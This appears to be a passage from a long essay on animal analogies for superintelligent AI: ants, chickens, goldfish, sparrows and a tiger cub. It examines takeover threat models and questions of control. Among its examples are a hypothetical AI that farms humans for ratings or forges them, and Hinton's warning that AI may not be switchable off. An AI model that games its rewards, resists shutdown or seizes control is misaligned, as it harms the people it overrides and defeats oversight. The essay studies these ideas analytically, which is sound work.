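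The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks a serious difficulty would remain even if developers solved this problem and a superintelligence gave human wishes as much weight as anyone could want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by ant-aligned humans.

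In the first, humans build bridges for ant colonies and spear anteaters, and take great satisfaction in both. They never study anything else, so when a disease starts killing the ants, they don't know what to do. In the second, humans are free to act as they like but still want the satisfaction of killing anteaters. They set up enormous anteater farms and release the animals right beside the colonies to spear them, and some ants get eaten. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody can explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

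The next three memoirs describe restrictions that would prevent such farms. In one, humans may study in their spare time but do only their usual jobs. In another, they may only give the ants information, and in the third, they may take only actions that an ant would recognise. In all three, humans identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but many colonies still die. In the fifth memoir, for example, humans can steer an infected ant away from its nest, but they may not use an antifungal drug because it is too far beyond anything ants understand.

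In the last two memoirs, humans have far more freedom. In one, they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, which stay on Earth because moving an anthill would violate a sacred concept. In the other, they appoint a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want from space travel, since an ant that could understand the question would no longer be much like an ant.

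Unlike Hawking's engineer, these humans would never flood an anthill. The ants still do badly in most of the stories, because they can only order what they can think of. Making a machine care about human wishes would therefore not be enough if the machine had options that humans could not understand well enough to have wishes about.

Conitzer concedes that real ants could never have aligned anyone, and that humans and ants both evolved whereas people build AI. He argues that this doesn't matter because he is asking what successful alignment would look like, not how to achieve it. That seems fair. A more important difference is that humans can learn new concepts and ants mostly can't. Nobody in 1800 had heard of an antifungal drug, but a time-travelling doctor could have explained one in an afternoon, and patients could then have decided whether to take it. So restrictions that are fatal to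 the ants, such as allowing a machine only to answer questions, might leave humans much better off.

Conitzer also considers the possibility that humans could follow a machine's reasoning with enough effort and help. In that case, he says, they could still usefully weigh in on decisions, and the relationship would not be like ours with ants. He is not confident that they could follow it, noting that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after its discovery. He also suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, such as one far better than humans at engineering but not at everything. Their methods might work on that machine but fail on one as far beyond us as we are beyond ants.

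## What does the comparison with farm animals claim?

Someone who compares humans to livestock is claiming that a superintelligence would take a close interest in us and want plenty of us alive, because it would get something out of us. A poultry farmer keeps track of what the chickens eat, how warm the shed is and how fast they are putting on weight, while a builder who destroys an anthill doesn't think about the ants. Humanity would survive, and might even multiply, but human lives could still be terrible.

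### More animals, shorter lives

Farm animals have done extremely well if success is measured by population. The historian Yuval Noah Harari writes in his 2015 essay *Industrial farming is one of the worst crimes in history* that ten thousand years ago the chicken was a rare bird found only in small parts of South Asia. Billions of chickens now live across almost every continent. Harari's *Homo Deus* (2016) compares 1.5 billion domesticated cows with 900,000 African buffalo.

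People killed about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, or nearly eleven for every person on Earth, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). That was about 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Four Paws (2026), an animal welfare charity, breaks the total down into 78.5 billion chickens, 4.2 billion ducks, 1.5 billion pigs and smaller numbers of other animals. The total excludes fish because the FAO records them by weight.

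The total is so high partly because the animals' lives are so short. Green Queen, a food news site, reports an estimate that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, about 23 billion at any one time. That implies about 31 billion farmed land animals are alive in total. If farmers kill nearly 88 billion a year, the average animal lives for roughly four months. Farmers usually slaughter chickens bred for meat at around six weeks, though a chicken can live for five years or more. Killing them young lets a farmer raise several flocks a year in the same shed.

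Harari offers an explanation of how farm animals became numerous but miserable. Wild animals evolved urges to roam, explore and build nests because these helped them survive and breed. On a farm, people provide the food and arrange the breeding, so the animals no longer need these urges but still feel them. A hen in a bare cage will try to build a nest and fail, but her eggs will sell just as well. In *Were animals the main victims of history?*, Harari calls domesticated cows and chickens an evolutionary success story and also "among the most miserable creatures that ever lived".

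When a wild species is starving or sick, its numbers usually fall. Farm animals can be starving or sick without their numbers falling, because farmers replace the animals they lose. A superintelligent AI that kept humans for some purpose could also replace the ones it lost, so a population of 80 billion people would not be evidence that any of them had a life worth living.

### Warwick's labourers

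Samuel Butler, who included cattle and sheep in his comparison, thought that being useful would earn humans kind treatment. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, expected the opposite. In his book *March of the Machines* (1997), he asked whether humans will be at the mercy of intelligent robots that treat them as humans treat animals today. In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) told readers of Times Higher Education to be ready for "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets".

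He republished the book in 1998, slightly revised, as *In the Mind of the Machine*. *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg* (Fehlinger, 1999), a mailing list post, quotes its picture of the year 2050. In it, machines keep many humans as labourers because humans can follow simple orders, cross rough ground and climb into awkward spaces. The machines castrate them, trim their brains to remove anger and abstract thought, and work them for almost 16 hours a day from the age of 12. Most are worn out by 27 or 28, and the machines then send them to an incinerator. Farmers do most of these things to animals. They castrate them, choose at birth what each will be used for, and kill those that are no longer profitable.

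Warwick wanted to convince readers that governments urgently needed a treaty to stop such machines from spreading. He doesn't seem to have come across as gloomy, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, to whom Fehlinger was replying, had just written that he would not fear the outcome if all of humanity could face the creation of superhuman intelligence with Warwick's "sense of enthusiasm".

### Harari's pigs and Hinton's chicken

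Harari, by contrast, uses the comparison as a guide to how "super-intelligent cyborgs" might treat ordinary people. In a passage of *Homo Deus* that Quotewise reproduces, he advises starting with how humans treat "their less intelligent animal cousins". He admits that the analogy isn't perfect, but says it is the best model people can observe rather than just imagine. Cyborgs are part human and part machine, so this is not quite a comparison with AI.

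Harari does discuss AI elsewhere in the book. Lewis (2016), in a hostile review titled *Homo Deus* for the magazine spiked, quotes him asking whether it would be acceptable for an artificial intelligence to exploit and kill humans for its own ends and, if not, why it is ethical for humans to do this to pigs. Harari is making a point about pigs here, and he uses the AI to make readers imagine being treated the same way.

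Harari's own picture of the future doesn't look much like a farm. He writes of a "useless class" of people whom nobody could employ, in a passage that appears in LitCharts' *Yuval Noah Harari Character Analysis*. In *Planet of the apps*, a Financial Times review, Thornhill (2016) quotes Harari's suggestion that humans may "join the mammoths and the Chinese river dolphins in oblivion" and asks whether computers will treat us as we treat chickens. These fates are very different, since mammoths are extinct and chickens are more numerous than ever. Thornhill notes that Harari offers his scenarios as possibilities, not prophecies.

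Geoffrey Hinton's line about the chicken became well known in 2025, but he was using it by 2023. Time (2023) quotes him as saying that AI will get smarter than us and take over, and that anyone who wants to know what that feels like should "ask a chicken". In May 2025 he told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ that a chicken could also tell us what it is like "not to be the apex intelligence" (*The good, the bad, and the apocalypse*, 2025). He wanted listeners to see that being second in intelligence would be a bad position, and that they shouldn't count on being able to switch the AI off.

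Hinton's chicken comparison, like the gorilla comparison, is an argument about power, but it uses an animal whose life most people would hate to lead. He did not say that machines would farm us. In the same interview he said that superintelligence would be bad for people because "we'd no longer be needed", whereas chickens have bad lives because people want their meat and eggs.

### Would a superintelligence have any use for humans?

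The farm comparison assumes that humans would have something to offer the machines. In GE's interview *Are humans becoming more god like*, Harari says people have basically two types of skill, physical and cognitive. Machines that were better at both would have little reason to keep human workers. This makes Warwick's scenario of human labourers hard to believe, because machines clever enough to run the world could surely build a robot that climbs into awkward spaces.

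The roboticist Hans Moravec also wrote about 2050, but expected robots to do all the work. The Futurist (1999) reports that he thought humans might end up like animals in a nature reserve, or like pets. Moravec and Warwick both expected machines to surpass us, but they chose different animals, largely because they disagreed about whether humans would still have jobs.

A superintelligence could use the land and energy that keep a person alive to run more machines, so it would keep the person as a worker only if the person produced more with those resources. An economist might object that a worker can be worse at everything and still be worth employing. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by having one, because typing takes time away from surgery. But that example assumes the surgeon can't make a second surgeon, whereas a superintelligence could add machines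 to do the extra work.

Human labour might be useful to machines only until they had enough robots. Something similar happened to horses. A horse could pull a plough as well in 1960 as in 1920, but a tractor did more for the money. Farmers stopped replacing their horses, though nobody set out to get rid of them, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million to about 3 million over that period.

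However, most farm animals today aren't kept for their labor. Farmers keep hens because their bodies make eggs and nobody has found a cheaper way to make them. Even if machines did all the work, they might still have some other use for humans.

Several writers have suggested what use machines might have for humans. An article about Warwick in Salon (1999) mentions the film idea of humans as "living batteries". A resting person gives off about as much heat as an old-fashioned light bulb, and all of it comes from food, so the machines would get more energy by burning the food. According to Goethe-Institut's *Master or Minion?*, Warwick's 1997 book leaves humans only one role, as "the chaos in the system". Unpredictability can be useful, for instance to a program that keeps trying the same kind of solution, but a cheap circuit can supply it by producing random numbers from electrical noise.

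Data is a better candidate, since developers of language models already pay people to write and rate answers. But unlike a farmer, who needs new eggs every day, a machine can copy a book once and keep using it. It would need living people only to learn something that the records didn't contain.

A superintelligent machine might well want to study humans. I. J. Good's imaginary galactic zookeepers valued us as material for doctoral theses. We are the only species known to have built a technological civilisation, so a machine that was curious about other civilisations, or about its own origins, could learn something by watching us. But it might need only a few thousand people. Their lives would resemble those of animals in a reserve or a laboratory, depending on whether the machine wanted to observe them or experiment on them.

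A machine would come closest to farming humans if its goal involved them. Suppose that training on people's ratings gave a machine the goal of getting high ratings for their own sake. If only human ratings counted, it would need people to supply them, as an egg farmer needs hens, even if it could do every job better than they could. It might keep billions of people, breed them to be easily impressed and make them spend all their time rating. Nobody knows whether training would produce such a goal, and a machine that had it might forge the ratings instead.

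If humans turned out to be useless, that would not protect them. Hatcheries in the egg industry usually kill male chicks within about a day of hatching, because they can't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Billions are killed every year, and Our World in Data (2024) notes that the FAO's figures do not include them. Warwick's labourers face the same treatment, since "those who are not useful are removed".

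### A warning and an accusation

Hinton's remark works as a warning only if listeners already believe that chickens have bad lives. Anyone who thought chickens were happy would find it reassuring. To accept the warning, listeners therefore have to admit that people treat chickens badly, and some feel accused. They can accept the ant comparison much more easily, because few people feel guilty about ants.

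Animal advocates use the comparison mainly to accuse people of mistreating farm animals. In October 2015 the British charity Compassion in World Farming (2015) promoted Harari's essay on its website with his statement that the treatment of animals on industrial farms is "perhaps the worst crime in history". That claim rests on what happens to the animals and doesn't depend on AI. In *Homo Deus*, Harari uses AI to argue against one common defence of farming, that our greater intelligence and power entitle us to exploit pigs. By that reasoning, a superintelligence would be entitled to exploit us. He also suggests that people have become interested in the fate of "lower life forms" lately "perhaps because we are about to become one".

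The blog post *Talk to the Animals* (2017) quotes that remark and Harari's next question, whether we should value superhuman programs more than humans. The blogger thinks a more relevant question may be how the programs will feel about *us*. This returns the focus to fears about the machines, which Harari had used to make readers think about animals.

Lewis rejects the accusation. He argues that human life is worth more than a pig's because humans can think abstractly and imagine their goals before they act, not because humans are more powerful. He adds that this does not justify cruelty. His argument is a reasonable answer to Harari's question, because humans would still be able to think abstractly however far machines surpassed them, so a machine that farmed humans would be doing something wrong even if humans who farm pigs were not. But it doesn't answer the warning, because a superintelligence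 could understand the argument and farm humans anyway.

Lewis also argues that farms are harsh because a market economy turns animals into goods to sell at a profit, not because people are harsh. If he is right, the warning is more worrying, because a machine that kept humans for some purpose would need no more malice than the builder at the anthill to leave them miserable. It could do so as long as their misery did not reduce what it got from them.

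People who warn about AI often rely on the accusation without pursuing it. When Hinton made his remark about chickens, for example, he didn't ask anyone to help them. David Runciman made the opposite complaint about Harari. In a Guardian review quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Homo Deus*, he wrote that Harari cares about what happens to animals but writes about the prospects of humans with "a lofty insouciance".

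The futurist and blogger Nikola Danaylov gives the two messages about equal weight. In *Chapter 11*, Danaylov (2021) imagines an AI that sees itself as the pinnacle of evolution and uses this belief to justify enslaving and killing billions of humans. He says humans already justify killing 73 billion animals a year with a similar story about themselves, and he wants to end all such hierarchies, whoever is at the top.

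A listener can accept either message without the other. A poultry farmer who thinks that people matter far more than chickens can agree with Hinton, because a machine might not give people that priority. A vegan who agrees with what Harari writes about pigs can still think that no machine will ever be able to farm people.

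## Could a machine be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees or ants?

Warnings about AI that mention chickens or gorillas depend on machines being more intelligent than people, but not by any particular amount. Other writers have tried to draw the size of the gap. They place animals, humans and future machines on a single line or staircase, with a lot of empty space above the humans. They usually mean that we might understand a machine far above us no better than an ant understands us.

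### The village idiot and Einstein

In his lectures, Eliezer Yudkowsky would draw a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He said intelligence looks like this in everyday life because people only deal with other people. He then drew the line he thought people needed for AI, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. The last two were almost touching, and the line continued to the right. He explained the drawing in a 2008 post, *My Childhood Role Model*, which is reproduced on Read the Sequences.

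His line measures the distance between brain designs. Einstein and the idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and may differ only by minor genetic "engine tweaks". He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which was which, and that our descendants may not see much difference either.

But a chimpanzee has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum too. Its brain differs from ours in finer ways, but the two are similar enough that fairly modest changes in design must have produced the enormous difference in ability. Modest changes might then also matter a great deal between one human and another. The village idiot would not have discovered general relativity in a thousand lifetimes. On a scale of achievement in physics, he would be right next to the chimpanzee and far from Einstein.

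Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and similarly said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that end of the line for things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet. He had come across the idea at twelve, and he admits that reasoning from science fiction is a fallacy.

Nick Bostrom borrowed the scale for *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) explains that he used it to illustrate how large a machine's advantages over a brain could be, since people can copy a machine, edit it and add memory to it. Bostrom suggests that the idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. If so, steadily improving machines would pass through the human range quickly, and people would have little time between the first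 one that seemed as capable as a dim person and the first that outclassed everyone.

Machines have moved through the range of human ability at different speeds. Chess programs could beat some amateurs by the late 1960s but did not defeat the world champion in a match until 1997, so they took about thirty years to cross the human range. Language models have improved much faster at mathematics. In 2021 they still got many primary-school word problems wrong, and by 2026 they were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

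### Urban's staircase

In *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Tim Urban (2015) pictures intelligence as a staircase rather than a line. He first explains that a machine could be more intelligent than us by thinking as we do but faster, or by thinking in ways we can't. He considers the second far more important. If you sped up a chimpanzee's brain thousands of times and gave it ten years, he says, it still couldn't use a set of tools to assemble an intricate model, which a person could do in a few hours.

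A chimpanzee can get used to the sight of a skyscraper, but it will never understand that humans built it, or that anyone could. Urban then asks the reader to imagine a machine two steps above humans. Its advantage over us would be as great as ours over the chimpanzee, and we could not understand what it did even if it tried to explain. Near the top of the staircase, a machine would be to us as we are to ants. Urban also supposes that machines would climb faster as they rose. A machine might take years to get from the chimpanzee's step to the next, but only hours for each step once it was two above us. By ten steps above us, it might be climbing four steps every second.

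Tim Urban drew the staircase to rank consciousness in *Religion for the Nonreligious*, a Wait But Why post about becoming wiser. It places a bacterium below an ant, followed by a chicken, a monkey and a human. In the post, an alien one step above us might think of us as we think of a three-year-old. Three months later, in January 2015, he described the same staircase as showing cognitive capacity. He could easily relabel it because he hadn't measured either quantity.

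Comparing humans to three-year-olds suggests a very different future from comparing them to chimpanzees. A small child doesn't know who built the skyscraper either, but she can ask, and in a few years she will understand the answer.

### Snails, cockroaches and goldfish

In the same Reddit answers where he used the anthill comparison, Stephen Hawking wrote that if machines became able to improve themselves, an intelligence explosion might produce machines whose intelligence exceeds ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails". To show that something can be more intelligent than its ancestors, he pointed out that Einstein was smarter than his parents. That example shows that a small improvement is possible, but it isn't evidence for one as large as the gap between a person and a snail.

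By 2023 Hofstadter himself was worried about machines far above humans. He told the game designer Amy Jo Kim, in Game Thinking TV's *Gödel, Escher, Bach author Doug Hofstadter on the state of AI today* (2023), that AI might leave humanity a very small phenomenon beside something "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". When Kim called this an interesting thought, he said it was terrifying and that he hated it.

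Hofstadter had once expected machines to need hundreds of years to come close to the human mind, so his change of view is striking. But his reasons were mostly about speed and knowledge. He said a chatbot could do in a second what took him an hour, and that it knew vastly more than he did. A librarian who reads quickly also knows far more than most of her visitors, but they can still understand her. To justify the comparison with cockroaches, Hofstadter would need to argue that machines would also have Urban's other kind of superiority, the ability to think in ways that we can't.

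Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has compared people to goldfish in two ways. In October 2023 he asked a conference in Tokyo, "Do you want to be a goldfish?" He apparently had a picture of a goldfish in a bowl behind him (PYMNTS, *SoftBank CEO*). Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) shows that he meant people who refused to use AI. At that point, anyone could avoid becoming a goldfish by adopting AI.

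Two years later, Son extended the comparison to everyone. According to AFP's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* (2025), he told the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, that superintelligent machines would be 10,000 times smarter than humans, the same gap as between a human brain and a goldfish's, and that "we become fish". He meant this to be reassuring, saying that people try to keep their pets happy and that the machines would not need to eat us because they don't eat protein. Lee laughed and said he was now a bit concerned.

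### How high is a step?

A staircase gives a fair picture of what lies above humans only if all of these are true:

1. Intelligence is a single quantity, so that any two minds can be ranked.
2. The steps are of roughly similar height, so that "two steps up" means something definite.
3. The stairs carry on well above humans.
4. A creature on one step can't understand what happens much higher up, however patiently anyone explains it.

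The heights of Urban's steps are the easiest thing to check. He does not say what they measure, but the number of neurons in the brain is an obvious candidate.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | About 250,000 | – |
| Chicken | About 220 million | 880 |
| Chimpanzee | About 28 billion | 127 |
| Human | About 86 billion | 3 |

The human neuron count comes from Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, who in 2009 dissolved brains into a uniform liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples. Herculano-Houzel and Jon Kaas estimated the chimpanzee figure in 2011 from the size of its brain and the pattern in other primates. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues published the chicken figure in 2016, based on its wild ancestor, the red junglefowl. The ant figure is a commonly quoted round number, and the count varies a lot between species.

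If the staircase rises one centimetre for every billion neurons, the human stands at 86 centimetres, the chimpanzee at 28 and the chicken at about two millimetres, while the ant is too close to the floor to see. The step from chimpanzee to human is by far the biggest. If the staircase instead rises ten centimetres for every tenfold increase in neurons, the step from ant to chicken is 29 centimetres, from chicken to chimpanzee 21, and from chimpanzee to human only 5. The human step is therefore the biggest or the smallest depending on the scale, and the steps are uneven on both.

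Neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, though nearly all are in the cerebellum, which is heavily involved in controlling movement. This weakens the staircase further, because a reader who rejects neuron counts needs another measure, and Urban doesn't suggest one.

Son's figure of a machine "10,000 times smarter than us" also has no clear meaning unless someone says what to count. He may well have been comparing neurons, since dividing the human brain's 86 billion by 10,000 gives 8.6 million, about the number in a small fish's brain. But by that measure, humans are only three times as smart as chimpanzees and a third as smart as elephants.

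### Is intelligence one scale?

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to the idea that intelligence rises in steps. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish became reptiles, then mammals, then humans. Biologists now draw a branching tree, with every living species at the tip of a branch, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly thinks minds branch in a similar way. He says there is no scientific evidence for ranking, for example, an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it has hidden several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is not very intelligent in most other ways.

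He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He expects AI to be alien rather than superior, with various new kinds of mind that are each better than us at some things and worse at others. He also thinks engineers always face trade-offs, so no single machine will outperform humans at everything they do.

Kelly is right that many minds can't be ranked, but this doesn't mean that none can. One mind is clearly above another if it is at least as good at every mental ability and better at some. By this test, a well-rested chess grandmaster ranks above the same grandmaster after three sleepless nights, while probably neither a squirrel nor an octopus ranks above the other.

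Humans don't outperform even ants at everything. A desert ant can wander for hundreds of metres in search of food and then walk almost straight back to its nest across featureless ground by keeping track of its direction and distance. Most people couldn't do this. People still consider humans more intelligent than ants, not merely different, because they are thinking of abilities such as planning, language and invention. A machine could be far above us in the same loose sense.

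The argument about trade-offs is stronger, because specialised tools often do beat general ones. But a general mind can also use specialised tools. A mathematician with a calculator can do arithmetic as well as the calculator, and an AI agent can run a chess program to play chess.

Kelly also doubts that intelligence can go much higher than ours. He says that temperature, speed and space all have limits, so reason probably does too, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at that limit. We could be, but a limit on intelligence could also be far above us. The cheetah is the fastest land animal, and it is nowhere near the limit of speed.

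Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave a more specific reason to expect a limit. Brundage quotes him as saying that AI might hit "a kind of wall" because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, and that this could explain why whales and elephants, with their bigger brains, are not superintelligent. Chess shows how such a wall might work. A position typically allows about thirty moves, so a program that checked every possibility would need thirty times as much work to look one move further ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would gain only about two moves. However, chess programs came to skip most of the bad moves, and a program that looks only slightly further ahead than its human opponent can win every game.

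### Could people understand a much higher mind?

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that humans are far above chimpanzees but denies that anything could be as far above humans. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. A basic computer can run any program that a more advanced one can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks human understanding is universal in much the same way, so a machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we could use computers to make up the difference in both.

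Deutsch's "in principle" assumes unlimited time and memory. If a machine thought a million times faster than a person and spent a day on a question, a person would need about 2,700 years to go through the same thoughts. Kelly objects that no real computer has unlimited time or memory. He is responding to people who use universal computation to argue that silicon can think like a brain, but his objection applies equally to Deutsch.

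People can usually understand a discovery without repeating the whole search for it. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's last theorem, and a specialist can now study the proof in months. But some explanations are long even after people have tidied them up. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and few people have ever understood all of it.

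A more basic problem is that someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. A clerk with enough time and paper could work through every step of a language model's calculation by hand without learning what the conversation was about. So the universality of computers doesn't show that human understanding is universal, which Deutsch has to claim separately. The growth of science is some evidence for that claim, but we would not have noticed any ideas that were permanently out of our reach.

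People were already arguing about this in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vernor Vinge's Singularity from thirteen people, including himself. Vinge's comparison with rabbits was only about who controls whom, but he had also suggested that beings after the Singularity would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish don't understand us because they can't understand anything abstract. Humans can understand abstract ideas, and have sciences of language, logic and computation with which to study other minds. A group of people can also understand things that no single member does, as with the 10,000-page proof.

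Another contributor, Damien Sullivan, anticipated part of Deutsch's argument. He wrote that the difference between a superior mind and ours might be large, like that between a computer with sixteen megabytes of memory and one with four kilobytes, but not like that between a computer and a wristwatch.

Nick Bostrom agreed that we might never be able to imagine what it is like to be a superintelligence, and that in this sense it could be to us as we are to goldfish. But he thought we could still predict a good deal of what it would do. He expected it to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he thought its makers could influence what it valued. He also warned that anyone who really believed the future was unknowable would have no reason to try to improve it.

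Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and he settled for the milder claim that progress made by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he found Hanson's view increasingly plausible. He imagined a creature whose conscious mind was not much deeper than a human's but whose hunches were extraordinarily good because they drew on a vast amount of unconscious work. It might be easy to talk to but unable to explain how it had reached its conclusions, much as people often can't explain how they recognise a face.

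Seventeen years later, Urban took the strong view without the doubts. He wrote on Wait But Why that "there is no way to know" what a superintelligence will do, and that anyone who pretends otherwise doesn't understand the word. He was still right to spend most of a very long post on what it might do, because Bostrom's distinction applies. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's next move, or she would be a strong player herself, but she can predict that it will win. If nobody could predict anything about a superintelligence, nobody could justify either the warning that it will kill us or the promise that it won't.

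### What happened in 2026

These arguments were abstract when no machine could do advanced research. In 2026, AI systems solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and people could examine how they did it.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). The problem concerns linear rules for moving the points of a space, such as rotations. In ordinary three-dimensional space, every linear rule sends at least one line through the centre into itself, as a spinning globe does with its axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar always holds in certain spaces with infinitely many dimensions. Claude's paper proves that it doesn't, by constructing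 a rule that sends no closed subspace (the counterpart of a line or plane) into itself, except the two trivial ones, the centre point and the whole space.

One of Anthropic's internal models found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

In this case, a machine found something that people had looked for and missed, and people could then read it. That doesn't look much like Urban's chimpanzee and skyscraper. Many problems are far easier to check than to solve. Anyone can check a finished sudoku, even someone who could never have solved it. So a machine can be much better than us at finding answers that we can still understand. The staircase leaves this out because it doesn't separate finding an answer from understanding it.

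The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is better evidence that machines have new ideas than a short proof, which might have been an easy one that people overlooked. The conjecture is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems, and OpenAI released the proof on 6 October with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. She could tell that it was new and what kind of thing it was, which a chimpanzee could not do with a skyscraper.

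These results also make it hard to keep suggesting that humans are at the top of the stairs, at least in mathematics. They don't refute Kelly in general, because mathematicians can make progress by thinking alone, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow. Kelly pointed out that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new.

Some mathematicians worry that people will stop understanding mathematics even though they are capable of it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, accept that AI can solve major problems. They object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, because mathematicians want to understand mathematics and solving a problem is only a proxy for that. A proof checker can confirm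 that a theorem is true without showing why. If machines produce proofs faster than people can study them, mathematicians may end up with many theorems that they know are true but nobody understands.

Being unable to follow a machine's reasoning wouldn't show that the machine was as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, even if it would feel that way. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians were unhappy because no one could follow the whole proof by hand. The computer was far less intelligent than any of them, and they could understand each case, but there were too many to work through.

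AI models did much less well outside mathematics in the same period. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the answers by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

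These models are hard to place on a staircase, because they could go above the mathematicians or below Epoch's staff. They are also hard to rank against one another. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but when Epoch graded the real work, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. So far, this looks more like Kelly's scattering of different minds than Urban's stairs. That could change quickly, because a weakness at research in November 2026 may be gone a year later, and a model with no weaknesses would be above us on almost any scale.

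### The higher steps

The evidence from 2026 is about machines that are better than humans at some things and worse at others. Urban's claim begins with a machine that is clearly ahead overall, and Hawking's snail comparison and Hofstadter's cockroach comparison are about machines much further ahead. Being able to follow a slightly better mathematician doesn't mean a person could follow one who was ahead by fifty times as much. A ten-year-old can learn from a twelve-year-old, and a twelve-year-old from a fourteen-year-old, but the ten-year-old would get very little from a graduate seminar.

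The famous problems are also a biased sample, because humans chose them. Mathematicians could state each one in their own terms and recognise an answer. In his 1998 replies, Vinge speculated that after the Singularity, people might be able to achieve any goal they could state and objectively measure, and then asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" If there are questions we could never think to ask, no list of solved problems will include them. Today's models are unlikely to raise such questions, since they learned mathematics from human papers and write their results in human notation.

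Better evidence would come from teaching. Suppose a machine spent years trying to explain one idea to willing experts, using every kind of example and exercise, and they made no progress, while other machines understood it at once and used it to build things that worked. That would be a real case of the chimpanzee and the skyscraper, provided the experts could rule out bad teaching as the cause.

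## What changes when AI is described as the animal?

The comparison can also be reversed, so that AI is the animal and humans are its keepers. An ant or a chicken has no control over what happens to it, but a keeper can train an animal, cage it, give it away or decide not to get one. People who describe AI as the animal are therefore often recommending a course of action, which depends on the animal they choose. I. J. Good hinted at this reversal in 1965 when he hoped for a "docile" machine. In most of these comparisons, humans are in charge for now, and the question is whether they can stay in charge.

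### An owl's egg

Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows. In Bostrom (2014), *The unfinished fable of the sparrows*, a flock tired out by nest-building decides that life would be easier with an owl to help them build, look after their old and young, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. Pastus, an elder, sends the flock to find an owlet or an egg. Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow, asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. Pastus replies that taming an owl sounds very difficult and finding an egg will be difficult enough, so they should start with the egg. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They find it very hard, especially with no owl to practise on, and the story stops before the others return.

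This suggests a policy of solving the problem of control before building a superintelligence, and slowing development if necessary. Scronkfinkle doesn't say that sparrows should never have an owl.

But the sparrows who stay behind get stuck partly because they have no owl to practise on. AI developers have had plenty of weaker models to practise on, and most of what they know about how models misbehave comes from testing them. This favours Agar's hope of correcting machines while they are still weak, which works only if the lessons still apply to stronger machines. Tests on a model too weak to harm people can't show whether a stronger one will try to.

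The fable is also too pessimistic in one respect. An owl will have an instinct to hunt small birds however the sparrows raise it, but developers train a model from scratch and have some influence over its goals.

### A tiger cub

Geoffrey Hinton compares AI to an animal that has already been born but hasn't grown up. He told CBS News in April 2025 that we are like somebody with a "really cute tiger cub", who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He offered this as the best way to understand the situation "emotionally", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He put the chance of AI taking over at 10% to 20% and called that a "wild guess".

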